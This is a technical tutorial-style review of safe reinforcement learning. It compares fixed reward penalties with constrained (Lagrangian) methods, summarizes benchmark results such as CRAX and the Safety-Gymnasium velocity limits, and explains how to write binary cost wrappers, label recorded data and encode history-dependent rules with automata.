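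If the ordinary reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an unsafe action can at best earn $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and $-C$ from then on. A safe action can at worst earn $r_{\min}$ forever. Multiply both discounted totals by $1-\gamma$, and the safe action is always better if

$$r_{\min} > (1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H^*} C,$$

which rearranges to the condition on the penalty:

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

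For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty $C$ has to exceed about 0.11 if the delay $H^*$ is 10, and about 1.73 if $H^*$ is 100. A longer delay requires a larger penalty because the agent collects more reward before the penalty starts and discounting shrinks the penalty more.

These values look small because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever. The equivalent one-time penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or about 10.6 in the first case. If a wrapper ends the episode after an unsafe event and subtracts $C$ only once, the penalty is 100 times too small. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their implementation by giving unsafe states a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$.

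The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, so an agent can still enter unsafe states while it is learning. To reduce this, Thomas and colleagues had their agent learn a model of the dynamics and train partly on predictions a few steps ahead. They tested it on Hopper, Ant, Half Cheetah and a humanoid robot, and removed the bonus for staying healthy wherever there was one, because it already rewards the agent for not falling. The agent's returns were similar to those of several safe RL algorithms, including Lagrangian ones, with far fewer violations. Those algorithms had no learned model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

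Random dynamics make the required penalty larger. If picking fast in the one-step example caused an accident only once in 1,000 tries, the penalty per accident would have to exceed 600 to make picking slow the better choice. The agent would rarely see an accident, and a single one would outweigh hundreds of ordinary rewards. If every way of doing the task carries some risk, as in Frozen Lake, a large enough penalty makes the agent abandon the task.

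*ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimize the probability of reaching unsafe states, and gives an algorithm that estimates this penalty during training. This suits a designer who wants the lowest possible probability of an accident, but it does not let the designer specify a probability such as 10%.

### Penalizing only the episodes that go over budget

A penalty can enforce a budget above zero if the agent keeps track of the cost it has accumulated. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues add this total to the state and penalize only the episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the resulting policy keeps the expected cost within the budget.

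The policy may still be more cautious than it needs to be. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent chooses among three routes with a cost budget of 4. Two routes give a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third gives a reward of 3 at a cost of 3. To keep the policy random, each route must have a probability of at least 10%. Their method first finds a policy within the budget at a penalty of 1.1, and the Lagrangian method first does so at 2.6. Both policies choose the third route 80% of the time, for an average reward of 4. Choosing it half the time would give an expected cost of exactly 4 and an average reward of 5.5.

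The difference is clearer when the cost is binary and the budget is below 1, because a single event then puts an episode over budget. In the one-step example, a large enough penalty of this kind makes the agent always pick slow. The method better suits the stricter requirement that no episode exceed the budget. Jiang and colleagues show that it enforces this requirement as the penalty grows without limit.

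### Choosing a number for safety

Even where some penalty would give the right behavior, the designer has to find it. Ray and colleagues argue that no formula turns a safety requirement into a penalty that the designer can confirm is correct before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

If the designer multiplies all rewards by 10 in the one-step example, the tipping point moves from 0.6 to 6, although nothing about safety has changed. The budget is still 0.3, because it limits how often the agent may pick fast. A person can also understand a budget without seeing the reward function.

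Spoor and colleagues measured how hard it is to find a good fixed multiplier. On each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten independent training runs for each multiplier. The best multiplier depended on both the task and the cost limit, even though they had rescaled the updates so that a multiplier of 1 gave reward and cost equal weight. This rescaling should have made the multipliers more comparable across tasks than raw penalties are.

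They then picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with multipliers that adjust during training. The fixed multiplier's average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases. It was far above the limit in the Ant task (506 against a limit of 400) and far below it in the Circle task (4.75 against a limit of 25). The basic Lagrangian update exceeded the limit in 4 cases, never by more than 3, and PID control, with a single group of settings, exceeded it in 7. Adjusting the multiplier therefore doesn't guarantee that the cost stays within the limit, but the basic update came closer to the limits than a fixed value chosen after 250 training runs per task.

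Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. The budget marks that point, and an agent that has reached it can concentrate on the task. A penalty has no such point, so in the one-step example a penalty of 0.7 pushes the cost from the permitted 0.3 down to 0, losing 0.18 of reward for safety that the designer didn't ask for. This argument is more convincing for something like a temperature limit than for collisions with people, where preventing even one more is worthwhile.

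Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. A constraint alone doesn't ensure this either. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained algorithms on a humanoid robot with a speed limit. All four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training.

Ray and colleagues have a second reply to the objection that a badly written cost function only moves the specification problem. They conjecture, but don't test, that separating the cost from the reward may make safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A cost for striking a person applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an agent that reuses a cost function also reuses its mistakes.

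### Can a single reward express a constraint?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this is always true, some reward should be able to express a constraint.

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, because combining rewards and costs into one number generally isn't enough to solve them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) similarly proves that some other tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the agent's current state and action and not on its history. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

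*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) instead asks what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. It proves that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, provided the discount factor may vary from step to step. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step is added to the start of both histories.

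A constraint can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small environment with two reward functions, but we can also show it with the fast and slow actions. Suppose the designer prefers any policy within the budget of 0.3 to any policy over it, and otherwise prefers more reward.

Independence means that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after both are mixed with the same share of a third option. The designer prefers always slow to always fast, because always fast is over budget. Suppose we mix each with slow, using 70% slow and 30% the original policy. The first mixture is still always slow and earns 0.4. The second picks fast 30% of the time, which is within the budget, and earns 0.58. The designer now prefers the second mixture, which violates independence.

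Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the policy that picks fast 30% of the time, B always slow, and C always fast. Any mixture that includes C is over budget and therefore worse than B, while A alone is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

The two sides agree on the mathematics but differ on whether a requirement that violates the axioms counts as a proper goal. Bowling and colleagues write that constrained MDPs don't always respect their notion of "goals and purposes", whereas Szepesvári treats constraints as a normal way to specify a problem.

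A benchmark designer doesn't have to settle this, because the hypothesis requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, while a designer usually only needs it to rank the best policy first. A penalty can therefore work for a budget of zero even when it ranks the unsafe policies differently from how the designer would.

### Penalties and constraints on CRAX

CRAX directly compares a fixed penalty with an adjusted one. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated algorithms on eight tasks: three in navigation, four in walking or running under a restriction, and one in which a robot arm reaches for a target. Each task has three difficulty levels, which differ mostly in how tight one restriction is. For the humanoid with a speed limit, for example, the limit is 100%, 75% or 50% of the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. They trained every algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds and used a budget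 of 25 per episode throughout.

This takes a lot of simulation. Tomilin and colleagues report that the full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

Most of the algorithms build on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which by itself ignores the cost. One version subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, while PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the weight. The table also includes two other constrained algorithms. P3O increases its penalty while the agent is over budget, and FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy. In each of the 24 combinations of task and level, the "win" goes to the algorithm with the highest reward among those that stayed within the budget.

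| Algorithm | Tasks within budget, Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

With eight tasks, 88% means seven tasks. The fixed penalty does as well as PPO-Lagrangian on Level 1, but on Level 3 it stays within the budget on only two tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the budget on only one task, which is in Level 1, with an average cost of 25.3. Two Level 1 tasks are weak tests, because PPO meets the budget on them without using the cost.

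The same penalty weight had very different effects across tasks. On Level 1, subtracting the cost from the reward led to an average cost of 1.0 for the humanoid with a speed limit and 150.8 for a robot pushing a block past hazards. In the Level 1 navigation task, the fixed penalty was stricter than necessary. The agent trained with it had a cost of 10.2 and a reward of 27.1, while PPO-Lagrangian used almost the whole budget, with a cost of 24.9, and earned a reward of 34.3.

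These results show that one fixed weight doesn't carry over between tasks, but Tomilin and colleagues tried only one, so another might. The budget carried over better. When they retrained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15 and 35, its cost followed the new limit in every task. Tightening the budget reduced reward more than loosening it increased reward.

PPO-Lagrangian kept costs low but also earned low rewards. In the Level 3 task, where a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground, it stayed within the budget with a cost of 1.4 but made essentially no progress, earning a reward of 0.0. In the Level 2 navigation task, it earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while P3O earned 64.1 at a cost of 23.4, which was within the same budget.

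Some of this may be due to tuning. PPO has a setting that limits how much the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the Level 1 block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25 to 81, and its cost stayed just under 25.

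## Writing a binary cost for an existing environment

When a fixed penalty can't express a safety requirement, the designer has to add a separate cost. The code is short, but deciding which event to count and where to set the threshold is harder. Several published conversions use thresholds chosen mainly to make the task a good test for algorithms, and these thresholds are a poor guide to what would cause harm.

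### The procedure

There are five steps:

1. Name the unsafe event precisely enough that two people watching the same episode would agree on when it happened. "Running too fast" is too vague, but "moving at more than 3.2 meters per second" is precise.
2. Find the variables that reveal the event. They may be in the observation, in `info` or in the simulator's physics state.
3. Write an indicator, which is the true-or-false test behind a binary cost.
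4. Return the result as a cost from a wrapper.
5. Leave the dynamics and the reward unchanged, so that published scores for the original environment still apply to the unconstrained baseline.

For Half Cheetah with a speed limit, the whole wrapper is:

```python
class SpeedCost(gymnasium.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, limit):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.limit = limit

    def step(self, action):
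        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        info["speed"] = abs(info["x_velocity"])
        info["cost"] = float(info["speed"] > self.limit)
        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

This version returns five values, with the cost in `info`. Safety-Gymnasium has a converter that changes this to the six-value form, and a helper that applies ordinary Gymnasium wrappers to a six-value environment by converting it to five values and back.

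The wrapper also records the speed, so anyone with the logs can recompute the cost under a different limit.

Sometimes the reward already penalizes the event, as in CliffWalking, where a fall gives −100. A designer may have good reason to remove that penalty after adding a separate cost, but this creates a new task whose scores aren't comparable with those from the original.

Two quick tests are worth running on any such wrapper. The first runs the original and the wrapped environment with the same seed and the same actions, and checks that the observations, rewards and ending flags are identical. The second forces the event to happen and checks that the cost is 1 on the right steps, and 0 when the robot stays just under the limit. Even if both tests pass, the wrapper doesn't count an unsafe starting state until the first step, because Gymnasium's `reset` function returns no reward or cost.

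The order of the wrappers can also change what the cost means. The source code of OmniSafe (2023), a library for safe RL, contains three wrappers that show how:

- `ActionRepeat` applies each action several times and adds up the costs. With three repeats, a binary cost can reach 3 on a single decision by the agent. If the designer puts the cost wrapper outside the repeat instead, it checks only the last of the three states and misses an event that has already ended.
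- `AutoReset` starts a new episode as soon as the old one ends and returns the new episode's first observation. A cost wrapper outside it would examine a robot that is back on its feet, so a fall that ended the episode would cost nothing. `AutoReset` also moves the old `info` dictionary to an entry called `final_info`, and if the cost is stored in `info`, the logging code has to look for the last step's cost there.
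- `CostNormalize` rescales the cost for training and saves the original value as `original_cost`. A budget of 25 unsafe steps applies to the original value.

Putting the cost wrapper directly around the base environment avoids the first two problems.

### The velocity tasks

Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks follow this procedure closely. Six MuJoCo robots earn reward for moving forward quickly, and the unsafe event is moving too quickly. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page defines the cost as

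$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_t > v_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v_t$ is the robot's current speed. If `info` has only a forward velocity, $v_t$ is its absolute value, so running backward too fast also incurs a cost. If `info` has a sideways velocity as well, $v_t$ is the combined speed $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$.

The exception is Swimmer, a chain of links that moves by swinging from side to side. Its cost uses only the forward velocity, because including sideways velocity would penalize the swinging that Swimmer needs to move.

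The developers set each limit at 50% of the maximum speed that a PPO agent reached after training for a million steps. There have been two versions of the limits:

| Robot | Limit in version 0 | Limit in version 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 | +98% |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 | −40% |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 | +37% |
| Half Cheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 | +11% |
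| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | +371% |

A humanoid moving at 2 meters per second is therefore safe in version 0 but unsafe in version 1, and a hopper moving at 0.5 meters per second is unsafe in version 0 but safe in version 1. The version history lists new limits but no change to the robots or their surroundings.

If the developers used the 50% rule both times, the reference agent must have changed. Its implied top speed rose from about 0.10 to 0.46 for Swimmer and fell from about 4.7 to 2.8 for the humanoid. The definition of "unsafe" depends on how well one algorithm learned in a million steps. A faster reference agent would raise the speed limit for every other agent. A limit based on injuries or damage to the robot would not change with the reference agent.

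The rule behind the humanoid's speed limit has no connection to walking. The current limit of 1.4 meters per second is close to normal human walking speed, so it could easily be mistaken for a limit chosen for safety, but the earlier limit was closer to a jog.

The rule is still useful because it sets a limit for all six robots in the same way, despite their different bodies, and the constraint is likely to bind, since the reward favors speeds well above the limit. A designer with no particular application in mind also has no physical limit to use instead. The velocity tasks are therefore reasonable for comparing how algorithms handle a constraint, but a low cost on them is weak evidence that a robot is safe. As with other costs computed from `info`, reported results also need to include the version number.

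The rule is older than Safety-Gymnasium, but it used to set a budget for the accumulated cost instead of a speed limit for each step. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* uses the speed itself as the cost and bases the budget on 50% of a PPO agent's speed. The budget is 82.75 for Hopper and 20.14 for the humanoid.

These two costs permit different behavior. Suppose the limit is 2 meters per second, and a robot runs at 4 for half of an episode and stands still for the other half. Its average speed is 2, so it meets a budget on total speed, but the indicator cost records a violation on half of the steps.

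The 2023 paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium defines the cost as the magnitude of the robot's velocity in the main text and as the indicator in the appendix. Its results fit the indicator. An unconstrained PPO agent on Half Cheetah had a reward of about 7,014 and a cost of 933. The reward is forward speed minus a control cost, so a cost equal to the speed would have totaled at least as much as the reward over the 1,000 steps.

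The difference matters to anyone who reimplements the task. Under the main text's definition, the paper's budget of 25 would limit the robot to an average of 0.025 meters per second, so it would barely move.

The same result shows how quickly a reference agent becomes outdated. This PPO agent averaged at least 7 meters per second, but the two versions of the Half Cheetah limit imply that the reference agent's top speed was only about 5.8 or 6.4.

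Researchers have continued to use the rule. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) tests its algorithm on four of the robots, with the same indicator and 50% threshold.

### Position limits

Another group of conversions limits where a robot can go. They come from inverse constrained RL, in which researchers use an algorithm to try to infer a constraint from demonstrations by an agent that obeys it. To check the result, they need environments where they already know the true constraint.

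In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built constrained environments from MuJoCo robots, with a binary cost for breaking the constraint. Half Cheetah, Ant and Walker must not go further back than $x = -3$, and Swimmer must not go further forward than $x = 0.5$.

Some of the modified environments also have new rewards, and the position limits matter only because of them. The standard Half Cheetah reward is negative for moving backward, so a well-trained agent runs forward and never gets near $x = -3$. In the modified version, the reward depends on the distance the robot moves between steps, and moving backward is easier than moving forward, so an agent trained on this reward alone tends to run backward past $x = -3$. Because the rewards differ, scores from the standard Half Cheetah can't serve as a baseline.

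Liu, Luo and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by experiment, to make sure the constraints "matter". They looked for limits that a PPO agent tends to break but a PPO-Lagrangian agent can learn to stay within, usually while earning less reward.

The position limits are meant to stand in for obstacles, but the simulator has nothing at $x = -3$ for the robot to detect or hit. This is acceptable for inverse constrained RL, where the aim is to recover a known rule, but it would be a poor test of whether a robot can avoid obstacles.

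The agent also needs to observe its position. By default, Gymnasium leaves the x-coordinate out of the observation for robots such as Hopper, to encourage behavior that doesn't depend on position. A designer who adds a position limit should set `exclude_current_positions_from_observation` to false. Otherwise, the agent will incur a cost for crossing the limit without being able to observe how close it is.

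In a fifth environment, Biased Pendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The reward per step is 0.1 when the cart is at or to the right of $x = 0$, and rises to 1 at $x = -0.01$. The cost applies from $x = -0.015$ leftward. The agent can therefore collect the full reward at no cost in the 0.005-wide strip between these last two points. In principle, the constraint doesn't reduce the reward, and the difficulty is stopping the cart precisely.

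The clearest case of choosing a threshold for usefulness comes from the same benchmark's highway-driving task, which uses recordings of traffic on German highways. Liu, Luo and colleagues limited the car's speed to 40 meters per second (144 kilometers per hour) and required a distance of at least 20 meters from other vehicles. They had first tried stricter limits:

- **Speeds of 30 and 35 meters per second** would have been closer to the legal limit in most countries. But the recordings come from highways without a speed limit, and in many scenarios the car starts above 35 meters per second. It has then broken the constraint before the agent takes any action.
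- **Distances of 40 and 60 meters** would have been closer to the recommended two-second gap, which is 60 meters at the average speed of about 30 meters per second. Agents trained with these limits often drove off the road to keep their distance.

The final limit of 20 meters is a gap of about two-thirds of a second at that average speed. The algorithms can learn to keep this distance, but an agent with zero cost could still be following much too closely by the standard the researchers cite.

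The off-road driving also shows that when a designer adds only one cost, an agent can reduce one kind of unsafe event by causing another that has no cost. A designer who counts only the distance violations would record this as an improvement.

Later work, such as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reuses the MuJoCo position limits of −3 for the walking robots, 0.5 for Swimmer and −0.015 for the pendulum. Sharing limits makes results easier to compare, but the choice of these values depended on the original agents and rewards.

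### Joint, slider and force limits

The constraints in the Real-World RL suite have a more direct link to physical damage. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes this suite, which adds delays, noise, constraints and other practical difficulties to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Its constraints are meant to stop the robot from harming itself:

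| Robot | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position on the track (the slider), cart acceleration, speed of the pole when nearly upright |
| Walker | Joint angles, joint speeds, dangerous falls, upright torso |
| Quadruped | Joint angles, joint speeds, upright torso, force on the feet |
| Humanoid | Joint angles, joint speeds, upright torso, force on the feet, force on the head and torso |

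Each constraint is a true-or-false test, such as whether the cart satisfies $x_l < x < x_r$, where $x_l$ and $x_r$ are positions near the ends of the track. Violating these constraints is easier to defend as unsafe than crossing an invisible line, because a real cart can hit the end of its track and a real joint can break if a motor forces it too far.

The tests are true when the robot is safe, so a binary cost is 1 when the test is false. This is easy to get wrong for compound conditions. The limit on the pole's speed applies only near the upright position, which the suite expresses as

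$$|\theta| > \theta_L \;\lor\; \dot\theta < \dot\theta_V.$$

Here $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is its angular velocity, and $\lor$ means "or". The pole is safe if it is far from upright or moving slowly. The cost is therefore 1 when the pole is near upright and moving fast.

The formula also limits $\dot\theta$ rather than $|\dot\theta|$, so a pole swinging fast in the negative direction would satisfy it. The formula for the cart's acceleration, $\ddot{x} < A_{\max}$, has the same problem, since it would allow any acceleration to the left. A designer who copies either formula should take the absolute value or confirm that only one direction is dangerous.

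Even these limits partly reflect a chosen level of difficulty. The `safety_coeff` parameter lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make each constraint harder to satisfy. Adjusting it is useful for studying algorithms, but the right value for a particular robot would have to come from the robot's specifications.

The suite can include the constraints in the agent's observation or only record them as a measure of its behavior. In the main constraint experiments, the agents ignored the constraints while the researchers counted violations, so these agents were unconstrained baselines. On the cart-pole task, violations were more frequent while the cart was swinging back and forth to raise the pole. An episode total would hide this pattern, so the cost is worth recording at every step.

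### Binary and graded costs

The total of a binary cost is the number of unsafe steps, which makes it easy to interpret. People also label events more consistently with a yes or no than with a number. This is one reason Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use binary costs in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, where they learn the cost from labels instead of writing it by hand.

The main weakness of a binary cost is that it does not reflect how severe the event is. Under the current limit of 3.2 meters per second, a Half Cheetah moving at 3.3 has the same cost as one moving at 7. If the budget is above zero, the agent has a reason to exceed the limit by as much as it can on the steps where the budget allows a violation, because extra speed increases the reward without increasing the cost. A graded cost, such as the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, removes this incentive,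 but the designer then has to decide how many small violations are as bad as one large one.

A binary cost can also be hard to learn from, because it is zero until the event happens. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) studied this by training a simple robot with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO (from *Constrained Policy Optimization*) in a Safety Gym task with hazard zones. Both algorithms reached an average cost of about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but they still had violations after training converged when the budget was 0.

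He and colleagues observed that the algorithms oscillate around a limit instead of meeting it exactly. This explains part of the failure, because the cost can't be negative, so any variation near zero puts its average above zero.

They first tried setting the budget below zero, which no policy can meet. CPO had almost no violations with a budget of −0.1 and none with −1, but its reward fell sharply. They attribute this drop to CPO optimizing only the cost while it is over budget, so with an impossible budget it does not optimize the reward. PPO-Lagrangian did no better with a negative budget than with zero.

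They then tried several costs based on $d_t$, the distance to the nearest hazard:

| Cost on each step | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, zero outside hazards | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| Distance moved toward the hazard, or 0 if moving away | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Same distance, but negative if moving away | Violations remain | Violations remain |
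| 1 if the robot doesn't move away, otherwise 0 | No violations, very poor reward | Almost no violations, very poor reward |

The third cost fails because its total depends only on the robot's distance from a hazard at the start and end of the episode. Without discounting, the sum of $d_{t-1} - d_t$ over $T$ steps is $d_0 - d_T$, because the terms in between cancel. A robot can therefore drive through several hazards and still have a total below zero if it finishes farther from a hazard than it started.

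None of these costs worked well for both algorithms, so He and colleagues searched for one automatically. Each candidate was a neural network with 41 parameters that computed an additional cost from the robot's sensor readings of nearby hazards. They started with 50 random networks and trained both algorithms with each one. They kept the 10% that led to the fewest violations, randomly changed them to produce a new set, and repeated the process. The search took about 54 hours on a machine with two graphics processors.

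Adding the best network's output to the original cost eliminated violations for both algorithms on the original task and on three others that the search had not used. These included tasks with pillars instead of hazards and tasks where the robot pushes a box. Rewards were somewhat lower. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, while CPO failed to earn any meaningful reward with or without the extra cost.

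The network had learned to assign a cost to the area just outside each hazard, which amounts to a safety margin. A hand-tuned margin also eliminated violations at its largest reported setting, but with a much lower reward.

He and colleagues conclude that indicator costs are a major cause of the remaining violations, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the problem is a cost that stays zero right up to an obstacle's edge. According to their appendix, the original cost in the hazard tasks was $\max(0, R - d)$, where $R$ is the hazard's radius and $d$ is the distance to its center. This cost already increases as the robot goes deeper into the hazard, and only the pillar tasks used a true indicator. Both costs are zero until the robot reaches the edge, and a margin fixes this. A binary cost with a wider boundary would also give the agent a warning.

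The learned cost may also have worked because it kept the algorithms over budget throughout training. The original cost fell to the budget of zero, but the sum of the original and additional costs never did. The algorithms were therefore always under pressure to reduce the cost, much as CPO was with a negative budget.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, keep the cost as it is and change the algorithm. They agree that with a budget of zero, existing methods tend to remain unsafe or lose most of their reward. They explain CPO's difficulty with a two-state example. From the first state, the agent can move to the second, where one action is risky and another is safe and earns a reward. The best policy is to move to the second state and take the safe action.

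While the policy is over budget, CPO makes whatever small change reduces the cost fastest. This includes visiting the second state less often, although the agent could make the visit safe by changing what it does there. In this example, CPO never increases the probability of moving to the second state, so if the untrained agent goes there half of the time, it can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

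Wagner and colleagues propose an algorithm that requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. They prove that an idealized version converges to the lowest possible cost in any finite MDP and, if the fraction is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost. Violations under a zero budget therefore don't prove that the designer wrote the cost badly.

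A third approach keeps the total cost the same but spreads it over the episode. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from recordings that end at the first violation, as they would if a human supervisor stopped the episode. A model learns to predict an episode's total cost from the steps so far, and the cost of each step is the change in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5, and then to 1 at the violation, the costs of the three steps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

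The total is still 1. The paper proves that if the totals match exactly for every episode, every policy has the same expected cost as before, so the constraint has not changed. A safety margin, by contrast, adds a cost to episodes in which nothing unsafe happened. The guarantee holds only for undiscounted sums, because with discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it larger.

These results suggest separating the cost the agent trains on from the cost the designer reports. In AutoCost, the agent trains on the combined cost, but He and colleagues choose the best network by the original cost. A designer who adds a margin or a graded term to help training can also report the count of the original binary event, so readers can see whether it has become rarer.

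### Adding a cost to recorded data

In offline RL, an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. A designer can add a cost to these recordings if they contain the variables that show whether the event occurred.

Sometimes a variable is missing but recoverable. With its default weights, Half Cheetah's reward is its forward velocity minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared torques. A log that contains only rewards and actions is therefore enough to compute the velocity:

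$$v_x = r + 0.1 \sum_i a_i^2.$$

If the reward on a step is 3.0 and the squared torques add up to 2.5, the velocity is 3.25, and the step has a cost of 1 under either version of the limit. With a reward of 2.9, the velocity would be 3.15, so the step would be unsafe in version 0 but safe in version 1.

Other variables can't be recovered if they weren't logged. A designer can't work out the force on a robot's foot from its speed, or the robot's distance from a person whom no sensor recorded. A log that keeps only every tenth step can also miss a short collision. Saving the raw measurements is better than saving only the cost, because the designer may later want a different threshold or a different event.

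Even with a correct cost on every step, the recordings may lack examples of unsafe or safe behavior. The paper on the Real-World RL suite notes that safety violations are likely to be very rare in the logs of real systems, and that operators often take safety constraints for granted without writing them down. Logs from careful operators may contain almost no unsafe events. In recordings of agents trained only for speed, nearly every step may be over the limit, with no examples of running just below it.

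*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents DSRL, a collection designed to avoid both problems. It contains more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, MetaDrive and BulletSafetyGym. It uses the format of D4RL, a standard collection for offline RL, with an added `costs` entry.

More importantly, Liu, Guo and colleagues added a range of behavior by training several agents on each task under different cost limits and recording all of them. They then plotted every episode by its total reward and total cost, and removed episodes from crowded areas of the plot. The remaining episodes range from cautious and slow to fast and unsafe, so an algorithm can learn from the same data under different cost limits.

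DSRL also includes filters that make the data worse in controlled ways. One removes episodes within a chosen range of reward and cost. For example, it can remove those with high reward and low cost, leaving data like that of operators who were either too cautious or too reckless. Another changes the totals of a percentage of high-cost episodes to a high reward and a low cost. This imitates lucky outcomes from a poor policy, and tests whether an algorithm will learn dangerous behavior from a few misleading records.

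## Unsafe events that depend on history or hidden variables

The speed cost for Half Cheetah can be computed from a single simulation step. Other unsafe events take longer to recognize. A driver who changes lanes four times in ten seconds may do nothing unsafe on any single step. A robot can also hit something its sensors don't detect. Some driving looks reckless to any passenger, even though nobody can write down the rule it breaks.

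A designer who knows the rule can turn it into an ordinary cost by adding memory to the environment. Hidden variables and unwritten rules are harder to handle, and the available methods leave some error.

### Why one transition has to be enough

Standard algorithms rely on the cost depending only on the current transition. They use only the current state to estimate future cost and choose actions. If the same transition is sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, the estimate averages the two cases and the policy can't treat them differently.

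In the MASA library's tutorial *LTL Safety Colour Bomb*, an agent that enters a bomb square has to stay there for one extra step before leaving. Moving off the square therefore breaks the rule only if the agent has just arrived.

Suppose the policy depends only on the agent's square, and it leaves an isolated bomb square with probability $p$ on each step. It then breaks the rule with probability $p$ on every visit, so it is completely safe only if $p$ is 0, in which case the agent never leaves. A policy that also depends on whether the agent has already waited can make it stay for one step and then leave, without ever breaking the rule.

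Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *RECREG* that when a rule is more complex than "never enter this state", a policy without memory may be unable to reach the required level of safety, or may give up reward to reach it.

### Turning a rule about the past into a cost

Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, supply the missing memory with a finite automaton. This is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads symbols. The method has four steps:

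1. Translate each transition into a symbol, such as L for a move left and R for a move right.
2. Feed the symbol to the automaton, which moves to its next state. The automaton starts afresh in every episode.
3. Assign a cost to the automaton's new state, usually 1 if the state means that the agent has broken the rule and 0 otherwise.
4. Add the automaton's state to the agent's observation, as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current state.

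One of their rules forbids "dithering", which in one dimension means moving left-right-left-right or right-left-right-left. The automaton has to keep track of the latest run of alternating moves. Here is what happens if the agent moves left twice and then starts to dither:

| Step | Move | Automaton's state afterward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | L | 0 |
| 2 | Left | L | 0 |
| 3 | Right | LR | 0 |
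| 4 | Left | LRL | 0 |
| 5 | Right | LRLR (violation) | 1 |

The agent moves right at steps 3 and 5, but only step 5 has a cost.

At step 2, the second move left interrupts the pattern that the first one began, but it can also begin a new one. An automaton that returned to its starting state at step 2 would have recorded only RLR by step 5 and would miss the violation.

The designer also has to decide what happens after a violation. Suppose the agent alternates for ten moves. If every move that completes a forbidden pattern counts, the cost is 7, for moves 4 to 10. If the automaton restarts after each violation, the cost is 2. If the violating state is permanent, the agent incurs a cost on every step until the episode ends. With a budget of 5, only the restarting version would allow the ten moves.

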